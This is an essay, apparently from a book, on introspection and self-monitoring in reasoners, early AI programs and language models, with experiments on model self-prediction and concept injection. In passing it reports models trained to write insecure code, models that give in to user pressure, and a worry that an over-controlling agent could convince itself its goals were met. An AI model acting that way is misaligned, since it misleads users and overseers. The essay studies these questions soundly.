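A reasoner could observe its thoughts well without thinking any better. Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020), in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, set out two main reasons for Kornblith's doubts about reflection. He argues that if a belief needs reflection to be trustworthy, the belief that results from the reflection should need it too, and so on without end. He also cites psychological evidence that reflection tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

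Kornblith (2019), in *Our Rational Nature*, adds that conscious deliberation relies heavily on processes that the thinker can't see. In his example, he weighs the reasons for teaching each of three topics in next term's seminar. He could teach many others, but only these three come to mind, and he is unaware of any reasoning that selected them. If the selection were poor, careful thought about the three wouldn't reveal it. The robot has the same problem when it compares two routes suggested by its quick module and the best route is one the module didn't suggest.

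Stephens and Tjøstheim accept much of this but reply that reflection often adds reliability. People can remember earlier experiences, look for patterns in them and change what they do in new situations. This is self-generalisation, which differs from examining a single belief more closely.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that 180 of the robot's 200 guesses about gates are right. When it reconsiders its guesses, it corrects half of the wrong ones but changes a tenth of the right ones to wrong ones. If it reconsiders all 200, it corrects 10 and spoils 18, leaving 172 right. Kornblith would expect this result. But suppose the robot finds from its log that 10 of its 20 mistakes were among the 30 guesses it made at dusk. If it reconsiders only those 30, it corrects 5 and spoils 2, leaving 183 right.

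Kornblith could object that the robot may also be wrong about the pattern. The robot can test this without reflecting any further, by comparing its first and second guesses with what it finds at the gates.

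## Programs built to monitor their own reasoning

Since the 1990s, a few researchers have built programs that keep a record of their own reasoning and use it to learn from their mistakes.

### Meta-AQUA

Michael Cox's program Meta-AQUA read short stories and tried to explain why the characters acted as they did. In *Introspective Multistrategy Learning*, Cox (1996) describes its central idea as storing the program's normal reasoning in structures, called reasoning traces, that the program can examine after a failure. Cox compares finding the cause of a failure to repairing a lawn mower. The owner can see a loose wheel, but if the lawn just looks ragged, he has to work back from the mower's path and may find that the fault lies with whoever was pushing it. Finding a fault in reasoning is harder because normally only the conclusion is visible.

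*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) uses a story in which a bored man, Elvis, asks Lynn to play ball, and Lynn hits the baseball hard. If the program's only explanation for hitting something is a wish to hurt it, the program predicts that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. The story then gives the real reason, which is that Lynn wants the ball to reach Elvis in left field.

The trace now contains the program's prediction, its grounds for the prediction and the explanation from the story. By comparing what it expected with what it got, the program can identify the type of failure:

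| | It expected something | It expected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Contradiction, or unexpected success | Impasse, or surprise |
| Nothing happened | False expectation | Nothing to learn from |

An impasse means the program tried to find an answer and couldn't. A surprise means it should have tried but didn't. Lynn's hit is a contradiction, because the program's explanation was wrong.

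This identifies the symptom but not the cause. Cox and Ram list sixteen possible causes. The program's knowledge, goals, methods or input may be missing or wrong, or the program may have had what it needed but failed to select it. To find the cause, Meta-AQUA searches a library of general failure patterns, each describing how a certain kind of mistake happens, and fits one to the trace. In Lynn's case, it should find that it treated a hypothesis as the answer because it had no alternative explanation to consider.

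Each pattern comes with a list of things to learn. Here, the program needs to store the new explanation, that people hit things to move them. It also needs to learn when each explanation applies, so that it doesn't explain a boxer's punch as an attempt to move his opponent. A planner then picks suitable learning algorithms and puts them in order.

The order in which the algorithms run matters because one can interfere with another. For example, one might delete all memories below a confidence threshold, while another raises the confidence of useful ones. If the deletion runs first, the program loses memories that the second algorithm would have saved. In Cox's comparison, the owner of a mower with a leaking petrol tank should weld the hole before refilling the tank.

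Forgetting was especially awkward to represent because a trace records events, and forgetting is the absence of an event. Cox and Ram tracked the contents of the program's long-term memory and working memory separately, so that a forgotten fact is in the first but not the second. If the delivery robot went to a closed footbridge, it could use the same distinction to work out whether nobody had told it about the closure or it had failed to look the closure up.

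Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on automatically generated stories. It performed significantly better when it set explicit learning goals than when they removed that step. When it ran its learning algorithms in an arbitrary order, it could do worse than if it learned nothing. They conclude that introspection is necessary for effective learning, but their results show only that it helps to decide what to learn and to plan the order in which the learning algorithms run. A program without a reasoning trace might learn equally well in some other way.

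Meta-AQUA could detect its own reasoning steps very well because it stored them as it reasoned. Its programmers did the classifying when they wrote the failure patterns, and Cox's thesis leaves learning new patterns to future research. In this example, the program generalised about why people hit things. A generalisation about its own reasoning would have been something like "my explanations of sports are usually wrong".

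### The metacognitive loop

Meta-AQUA needed a detailed theory of how its reasoning could fail. Anderson and Perlis (2005) argue in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* that a program can benefit from noticing that something is wrong even if it can't work out what. They mention a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. If it had detected that it wasn't moving forward as it was supposed to, it could at least have tried something else.

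The "metacognitive loop" has three steps. The program notes an anomaly (a departure from what it expected), assesses it by comparing it with a stored list of types, and then puts a response into effect. For example, a program waiting for a friend at a restaurant expects to see her at noon. When she doesn't appear, it holds two contradictory statements, "I see her" and "I don't see her". It classifies this as a missed appointment, for which the first listed response is to phone. If no type fits, it can ask for help, try things at random or give up.

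The loop runs on a logic in which every inference takes one time step. A program can therefore check what it had concluded by a given time and detect when its attempt to fix a problem is taking too long.

Anderson and Perlis tested the idea on programs that learn by trial and error. They put each learner in an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, enough to learn to collect the rewards very well, they abruptly changed what the rewards were worth. The bigger the change, the worse the ordinary learners did, presumably because they had more to unlearn.

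Anderson and Perlis then added a simple monitor that tracked how much reward the learner was getting and how often. After the rewards had failed to match the monitor's expectations three times, the learner discarded everything it had learned and started again. This crude rule beat ordinary learning after large changes. Starting again is often wasteful after small ones, so they also built a monitor that could choose its response. If rewards were taking too long to arrive, it first treated this as a sign that the learner was going round in circles and made it explore more for a while. It ordered a fresh start only if that didn't help or if the rewards themselves had also changed a lot. This version did best overall, though it did less well after medium-sized changes.

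The experiment also showed that some things are much more useful to monitor than others. The time between rewards was an extremely good sign of how the learner was doing and the average reward per turn was of little use, though a designer might easily have guessed the opposite.

Whether these learners were monitoring their thoughts is debatable. They tracked rewards, which anyone watching the grid could have counted. Their expectations were generalisations from their own experience, but about results rather than reasoning. Similarly, the delivery robot might know that parcels are arriving late without knowing which of its guesses caused the delays.

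Two other programs came closer. One steered with a neural network, while a separate monitor recorded each collision and its circumstances. The monitor could then retrain the network on particular kinds of input, and the program learned to navigate faster as a result. This is close to what the delivery robot needs, but the program couldn't reason with what it had learned because that was stored in the network's weights.

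The other program, ALFRED, took orders about trains. When a user asked an older system to "send the Metro to Boston", it replied only that it couldn't process the request. ALFRED identified the unfamiliar word and asked what it meant. Once the user explained that "Metro" meant "Metroliner", ALFRED could carry out the order. It represented words separately from their meanings, so it could tell that it knew only the spelling of "Metro".

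### A gardener that failed to explain itself

Cox and Perlis later worked together on MIDCA, a general design for an agent with two levels. The lower level perceives, plans and acts in the world. After each phase, the upper level examines a trace of that phase and can make changes. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version to complete the cycle, from noticing a failure of reasoning to correcting its cause. The upper level explains failures using patterns like Meta-AQUA's.

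They tested it in a simulated garden, where the agent had to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. The agent had no information that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. Suppose it sprays a weed and the native plant next to it dies. The lower level detects the unexpected result and searches for an explanation, but finds none.

The upper level has its own expectations, which are about thinking. One of them is roughly:

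unexpected event → try to explain it → have an explanation

The trace contains the unexpected event and the attempt to explain it, but no explanation, so this expectation fails. The upper level then finds a pattern that fits: the agent had just sprayed and no other gardener was nearby, so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. If another gardener had been spraying next to the native plant, the lower level could have attributed the event to him, and the agent would have had no reason to doubt its knowledge.

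The upper level now sets itself the goal of learning what spraying does. It passes examples from failed plans to a standard learning algorithm, which might infer that spraying a square also kills whatever is in the square to the north. The agent adds this effect to its description of spraying and makes better plans from then on.

Cox and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 2,000 random gardens, 100 for each number of goals from 1 to 20. In the first experiment 75% of the plants were native, and in the second 60% were. The learning agent achieved a larger share of its goals than a standard agent in both, but its advantage was smaller in the second. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of herbicide couldn't have achieved every goal, because some weeds couldn't be killed without killing a native plant too.

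The standard agent in these experiments couldn't learn and would have kept killing native plants forever, so almost any learning should have beaten it. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that records which plants die after each spraying and gives those records to the same learning algorithm, without examining its own reasoning. Cox and colleagues consider such a comparison problematic because they regard deliberate learning as a form of metacognition. But without it, we can't tell how much the upper level contributed. The upper level may be most useful when an agent has hundreds of pieces of knowledge that could be at fault and has to decide which one to investigate, but the garden agent had only two main actions, moving and spraying.

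Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the upper level handled only one goal at a time and that its plans were very short; the one in the example had a single step, which was to learn. They also point out that thinking about thinking can waste time that an agent in a hurry needs for its task.

### How much of OSCAR was built

Pollock wanted OSCAR to redirect its own thinking through reflexive cognition, a more ambitious goal than repairing individual mistakes. In his later paper on the program, he writes that everything in the architecture had been implemented except reflexive cognition, although the project's web page, *John L. Pollock*, calls OSCAR "a fully implemented architecture for rational agents".

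Pollock's manual for the program has a chapter called *The Theoretical Basis*, which lists further gaps. Together, the two documents give this picture:

| Part of OSCAR | State |
|---|---|
| Defeasible reasoning | Working |
| Choosing goals and plans | Incomplete in the manual, implemented according to the later paper |
| Quick and inflexible modules | A place to connect them, but none included in the manual's version |
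| Inductive reasoning | Left for the next stage in the manual |
| Reflexive cognition | Planned |

An architecture is also only a framework. Pollock points out that someone would have to add sensors, limbs and many more rules of inference to make a working agent.

The working part of OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem prover of the time, on 212 logic problems. It could also revise its conclusions. In one test, Pollock gave it the premises that Jones was alive at time 20, that a gun was loaded at time 20, that someone fired the gun at time 30, and that firing the gun while loaded would kill Jones within 10 units of time. He asked whether Jones would be alive at time 50. OSCAR first concluded that he would, because things usually stay as they are. It then inferred that the gun would still be loaded at time 30, and withdrew its answer.

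OSCAR kept a graph of its conclusions, with links showing what supported each one and what counted against it. This was an excellent reasoning trace, and a fixed procedure used it to decide which conclusions to withdraw. But OSCAR didn't use the graph to form beliefs about its own reasoning, such as "I'm too quick to assume that things stay as they are". So it wasn't doing introspective monitoring in the sense used here.

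Pollock explained how he would add reflexive cognition to OSCAR. The program kept a queue of things to think about, and he proposed letting it reorder the queue, much as a student might decide to do the easy exam questions first. He also wanted it to be able to refuse a conclusion without knowing what was wrong with the argument, as mathematicians do when they "prove" something that can't be right. Both changes would need limits, because an agent with too much control could avoid thinking about problems with its favourite theories, or make itself believe that it had already achieved its goals.

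According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*, Pollock intended OSCAR to become an artificial person eventually. He died in 2009. As far as his own descriptions show, OSCAR never reached the stage of observing and generalising about its own thoughts.

### Where the categories came from

Hand-written categories worked in these programs because their worlds were small. A programmer can foresee most of what might go wrong with a gardener that moves and sprays. The categories would work less well for the delivery robot, which might attribute wrong guesses caused by bright green paint to its camera or map if nobody had listed paint as a possible cause.

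Anderson and Perlis designed their list of anomaly types so that it could change with experience, and they described an imaginary Mars rover that would go further. The rover classifies rocks with over 90% accuracy on Earth, but on Mars it labels almost everything "unknown". It tests itself on rocks it already knows and classifies them all correctly, so it infers that its categories may not suit Mars. It then sorts the unknown rocks into four new groups and asks scientists on Earth for advice. They tell it to merge two of the groups, and one of the others turns out to be a new type of rock. Anderson and Perlis said in 2005 that such a rover was beyond the state of the art, though perhaps not far beyond it.

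The delivery robot would have to do the same with its mistakes. It could search its log for groups of failed guesses that have something in common, but many of these groups would be accidental, because not every shared property is projectible. It would then have to test whether the property shared by each group also predicts failure in new guesses.

The path planner by Rabiee and colleagues did part of this job. It learned from examples where it was likely to fail, so nobody had to list blank walls as a problem. However, it had no general reasoning to connect that knowledge to anything else. Meta-AQUA and MIDCA could reason about their failures, but only in terms their programmers had given them.

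## Tests of whether language models know their own behaviour

A language model has no programmer-written list of the ways its reasoning can fail, and it doesn't store the rule behind each answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how such models work internally, notes that rule-based programs could show the rule they had executed, whereas a language model's computation is highly nonlinear. When asked why it did something, a model will still usually give a fluent answer.

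The model produces that answer as it produces any other text. It splits the conversation so far into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model learned these probabilities from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and developers then trained it further to act as a helpful assistant. Much of the original text consists of people explaining themselves, so after the words "I took the canal path because", "it was shorter" is a likely continuation whether or not distance affected the choice.

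In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. A human poet might well have done this, so the model was most likely imitating how poets talk about their work.

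### What would count as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. One of their examples, a model's account of how it wrote a poem, fails this test. The other, a model's estimate of its own sampling temperature, passes because the temperature affects the text the model writes and that text affects the estimate.

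Song and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but she hasn't introspected. Anyone else could read the thermometer too, so she lacks the privileged access that they require for introspection.

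Tests on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families suggest that models lack privileged access to their own temperature. When asked for a crazy sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature afterwards, even when the actual setting was low. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and both did no better than chance.

*Missing the Subject* argues that Comsa and Shanahan's definition and the similarly broad one by Kammerer and Frankish both leave out what makes introspection distinctive. One objection is that a language model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, possibly in a different data centre, and only a written record connects the steps. This matters less for self-generalisation. The delivery robot also depends on a written log. A model's trained weights, the numbers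 that determine how it responds, stay the same between conversations, so "I take risks" could be a true claim about how those weights make it behave.

Another objection is that a model estimating a temperature from a piece of text could easily mistake another model's state for its own, because the other model might have written the text. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. This is a strong objection to the temperature example, but it applies less clearly to a model that predicts its own behaviour without seeing any of it.

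*Missing the Subject* also describes a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the temperature and send readings to the owner's phone. The system monitors and regulates itself, but nobody would say that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that its states aren't mental. *Missing the Subject* argues that the monitoring process could be exactly the same whether or not the states are mental, so their definition of introspection doesn't identify a special ability.

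*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A model uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them.

A true report is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model takes risks. How the model arrived at that report matters when the model changes. If it describes itself as cautious because assistants in its training text usually did, it may keep doing so after further training has made it reckless.

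### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model knows things about itself that another model couldn't learn from the same evidence. They asked each model how it would respond to a prompt, without letting it respond first or write out any reasoning. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers checked the model's answer against what it wrote when given the original prompt separately.

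Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They gave each model 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that it hadn't seen in this training. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The figures for two of the models were:

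| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. General ability can't explain this, because GPT-4o was the stronger model but was much worse at predicting Llama than Llama was. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

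The self-trained models also got better at predicting how often they would give different answers, although their training examples showed only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7. A model trained on another model's behaviour improved only to 21.3.

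In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A fixed self-description learned earlier would have favoured the old behaviour, so this is good evidence that the predictions depend on the model's present state.

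Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then picking out the second letter. The delivery robot could do the same by running its quick module on a photograph of a gate to find out what it would guess. This may give the robot privileged access, but it doesn't require any generalisation. The robot learns what it would guess about one gate, and would have to repeat this for many gates to learn that it usually guesses "open".

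Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. A model can perhaps compute one word internally before answering, but probably not a whole story.

The models were no better than outsiders at predicting whether they would give in to pressure from a user, a habit that matters in practice. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when someone asked a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. Both had probably learned from their training examples which questions make Llama give in. The dispatcher could learn the robot's habits from its log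 in much the same way.

### Describing a habit learned from examples

A team led by Jan Betley came closer to testing self-generalisation in 2025. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the team fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour that were never labelled as either. When asked about themselves, the models could report the new tendency fairly accurately. Models trained to write insecure code could likewise say that their code was insecure.

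"I take risks" is a general claim about oneself, and it was true of these models. They can't have inferred it from their earlier choices in the conversation, because the conversation contained no clues to the habit. In other settings, a model that had just staked everything on a coin toss could easily infer that it takes risks by reading its own answer, as any other reader could.

A learned association is harder to rule out. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the original training text may have linked unsafe code with people's admissions that they write dangerous code. Training a model to produce the code could therefore make the admission more likely too. Plunkett and colleagues similarly allow that the training that made models seek risk may also have taught them to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

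Suppose the robot's planner and its speech program both read the same number for boldness. If an engineer raises the number, the robot will take more shortcuts and also describe itself as bold. The description is true, and if she changes the number again, the description will change to match. But the robot hasn't observed any of its choices, and it would call itself bold even if it had never left the depot.

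A later experiment makes this kind of explanation more plausible. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model can be made to produce such self-descriptions by training only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on for fine-tuning. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations could reproduce the full effect on its behaviour. If such a simple change can produce both the habit and the description, the model doesn't need a separate process that reviews its choices. The paper also reports that these patterns were specific to a domain, so they don't seem to belong to a general ability to describe itself.

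The training generalised in a loose sense, because it turned many examples into a single tendency. But there is no sign that the model kept those examples as a record of its own past choices. Without such a record, it couldn't check whether the examples were typical, whereas the robot can do so with its log.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a familiar human trait, so a model could have learned from people what risk-seekers say about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom always chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on the same five attributes each time, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

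score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is the weight given to an attribute, and each a is how much of that attribute the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives floor space a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −50, and the condos are equal in every other way. A large condo with high ceilings might score 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 1.0 = 22. A smaller one with low ceilings might score 80 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.2 = 38, so Macbeth would choose it.

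The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever showing them the weights. They estimated the weights that the models had learned from 5,000 new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlations were:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
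| Intended weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the weights GPT-4o used account for about 29% of the variation in its reports. This rises to about 55% after the extra training. The best result for people in a similar task is a correlation of about 0.80, or 64% of the variation. Models without the fine-tuning gave reports that had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

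The extra training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The researchers asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, and to report how they weighted each factor. The correlation between the reported weights and those reflected in the choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

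*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls Plunkett and colleagues' finding the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, but the finding doesn't show that the models observed themselves choosing. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning could have stored the preference weights as facts that the models later recalled, much as you might know that you dislike high ceilings without thinking about any particular flat.

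Those facts also needn't be about the model. The examples included instructions to imagine being Macbeth, so the model may have learned what Macbeth likes, as a person might learn a friend's tastes after seeing fifty of his choices. Another model trained on the same 5,000 examples could presumably have learned the same weights. Binder and colleagues wouldn't count such knowledge as introspective, because they exclude anything a model could infer from its training data.

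Models that haven't been trained to report how they would choose seem to know less about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, who gave models a scenario in which two decision rules could apply equally well and asked which one they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

### Judgements about language

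Song, Mahowald and Hu looked for self-knowledge in 21 openly available models without any fine-tuning. Their first test used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's own probabilities show which sentence it would be more likely to write:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If its answers drew on privileged access, they should match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities.

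However, two similar models tend to agree anyway, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for similarity, they found no additional advantage for a model judging itself. Even the correlations between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

Grammar might require an unusually difficult kind of introspection, so they also asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which had no correct continuation, so a model couldn't match its own probabilities on them just by knowing the right answer. Again, they found no self-advantage.

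These results show that a model's answers about language are a poor guide to its own probabilities. They are weaker evidence that the model can't introspect, because the questions were about English, not about the model. A model asked whether "The keys is here" is good English should judge the grammar, even if it would sometimes write the sentence. A fairer test of introspection would be to ask the model which of two sentences it is more likely to produce.

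Similarity between models also affects how to read *Looking Inward*. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their access to Llama's internal states, and Song and colleagues object that Binder's team didn't control for this. A stricter experiment would use a near-twin of Llama as the outsider. If the twin predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, the result would be hard to interpret. Resemblance might be enough to explain Llama's original advantage, but the twin might also have succeeded by simulating itself and using the result as its prediction for Llama, as you might predict your sister's order in a restaurant by thinking about what you would have.

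*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But it doesn't take these results to show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

### Results from 2026

Newer tests haven't settled whether models know their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will do. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and access to that reasoning may explain part of their advantage. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't do this, also had an advantage.

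*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and outside models with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model to predict how its own behaviour would change in different circumstances, and trained the other model on the same data. Training greatly improved the predictions, but the other model predicted the behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

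The difference may come from how much information the outsiders had. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the outside explainers had only the first model's inputs and outputs, while the outsiders in *Would this change your answer?* had the same training as the model. A model might at first have more information about its own habits than outsiders do, but lose that advantage once the outsiders have seen enough examples.

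*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences instead of tasks with a logical answer. These preferences don't follow from anything else, which makes them harder for an outsider to predict. A model that is only good at predicting text in general should have trouble guessing them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Privileged access may also depend on how capable a model is. In Binder's experiments, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less than one percentage point better than another model did, while GPT-4o predicted its own nearly 13 points better than Llama did. Failures in models with 8 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence about the much more capable models that people use now.

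## Experiments that read or alter a model's internal states

A model can describe its habits correctly without having observed them, and in most tests nobody knows what internal state it was in when it answered. Researchers can know the state if they create it themselves. If a researcher adds the activation pattern for bread, she knows that "I'm thinking about bread" is a true report. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that psychologists can't do this with people. Nisbett and Wilson could rearrange the stockings, but they couldn't put a particular thought in a shopper's head and then ask about it.

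The delivery robot's engineer could test its monitoring module in the same way. She could switch off the camera, write "the canal gate is open" into the planner's memory, and then check whether the module logged the belief and what source it recorded.

### Planting a thought

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Concept injection changes the numbers partway through the stack. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey does this in four steps:

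1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average activations. This leaves a pattern that is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, he explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
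4. While the model reads this question and answers it, he adds the bread pattern to its activations at the same layer.

The last step is a simple sum:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the model's ordinary activations at that layer, v for the pattern and α for the strength of the injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much larger values made the model incoherent.

Lindsey tested nine models made by his employer, Anthropic. The two best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials when he injected it at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. When he injected nothing, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. In one example, he injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

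Because false alarms are rare, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose an experimenter injects a concept on half of the trials, and the model reports one in five of the injections. There was almost certainly an injection if the model says "yes", but the chance of one is still 44% (0.4 / 0.9) if it says "no".

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to anything. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it didn't say yes any more often. He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

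- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the model didn't work out its state by reading what it had already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

Injection is a good way to test grounding, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes too. The timing of the report helps test internality. Opus 4.1 reported a thought at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it.

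The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about, an urge to write "bread" is enough to complete the sentence "I am thinking about". But that urge alone doesn't make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey treats a "yes" as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation and acknowledges that he hasn't demonstrated it directly.

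The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the thought. If the robot's monitoring module worked only when someone announced a test, most of its log would be empty.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

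A model might mistake an injected concept for something it has read. To test this, Lindsey gave models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. In some trials he asked them to name the word they were thinking about, and in others to copy out the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the question to models that process images, where researchers can vary the picture and the injected concept separately.

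Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use introspection when nobody asks them to look for injected thoughts. He put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect.

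The model therefore seems to rely partly on its own earlier activations to judge whether it meant a word. The robot could use such an ability to tell its own decisions from commands that somebody else had slipped into its log. Opus 4.1 also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, much as people explained their preference for a photograph they hadn't chosen. One answer can thus combine a report that depends on a real internal state with a made-up explanation of that state.

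In the last experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. In every model, the aquarium pattern in the activations was stronger than when he told it not to think about aquariums, although even then the pattern was slightly stronger than normal. The difference between the two instructions is evidence that models can control their internal states to some extent, but Lindsey notes that this control might not require introspection.

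For Opus 4.1, the test with unsuitable words worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, which was different from the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms operate in different circumstances. If so, these models have nothing like a single monitoring module, and success on one test is weak evidence about the others.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

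Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, separates the two. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest openly available models. The highest rates at any layer were:

| | Noticed an injection | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
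| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

These percentages leave out incoherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had 50, so Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed.

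Three further experiments support this. In one, Lederman and Mahowald made the model output the injected word before asking their question. This improved its naming of the concept much more than its detection of the injection. In another, they stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer. It detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Continued injection apparently makes the right word more likely as the model writes, so the model may name the concept without having recognised it.

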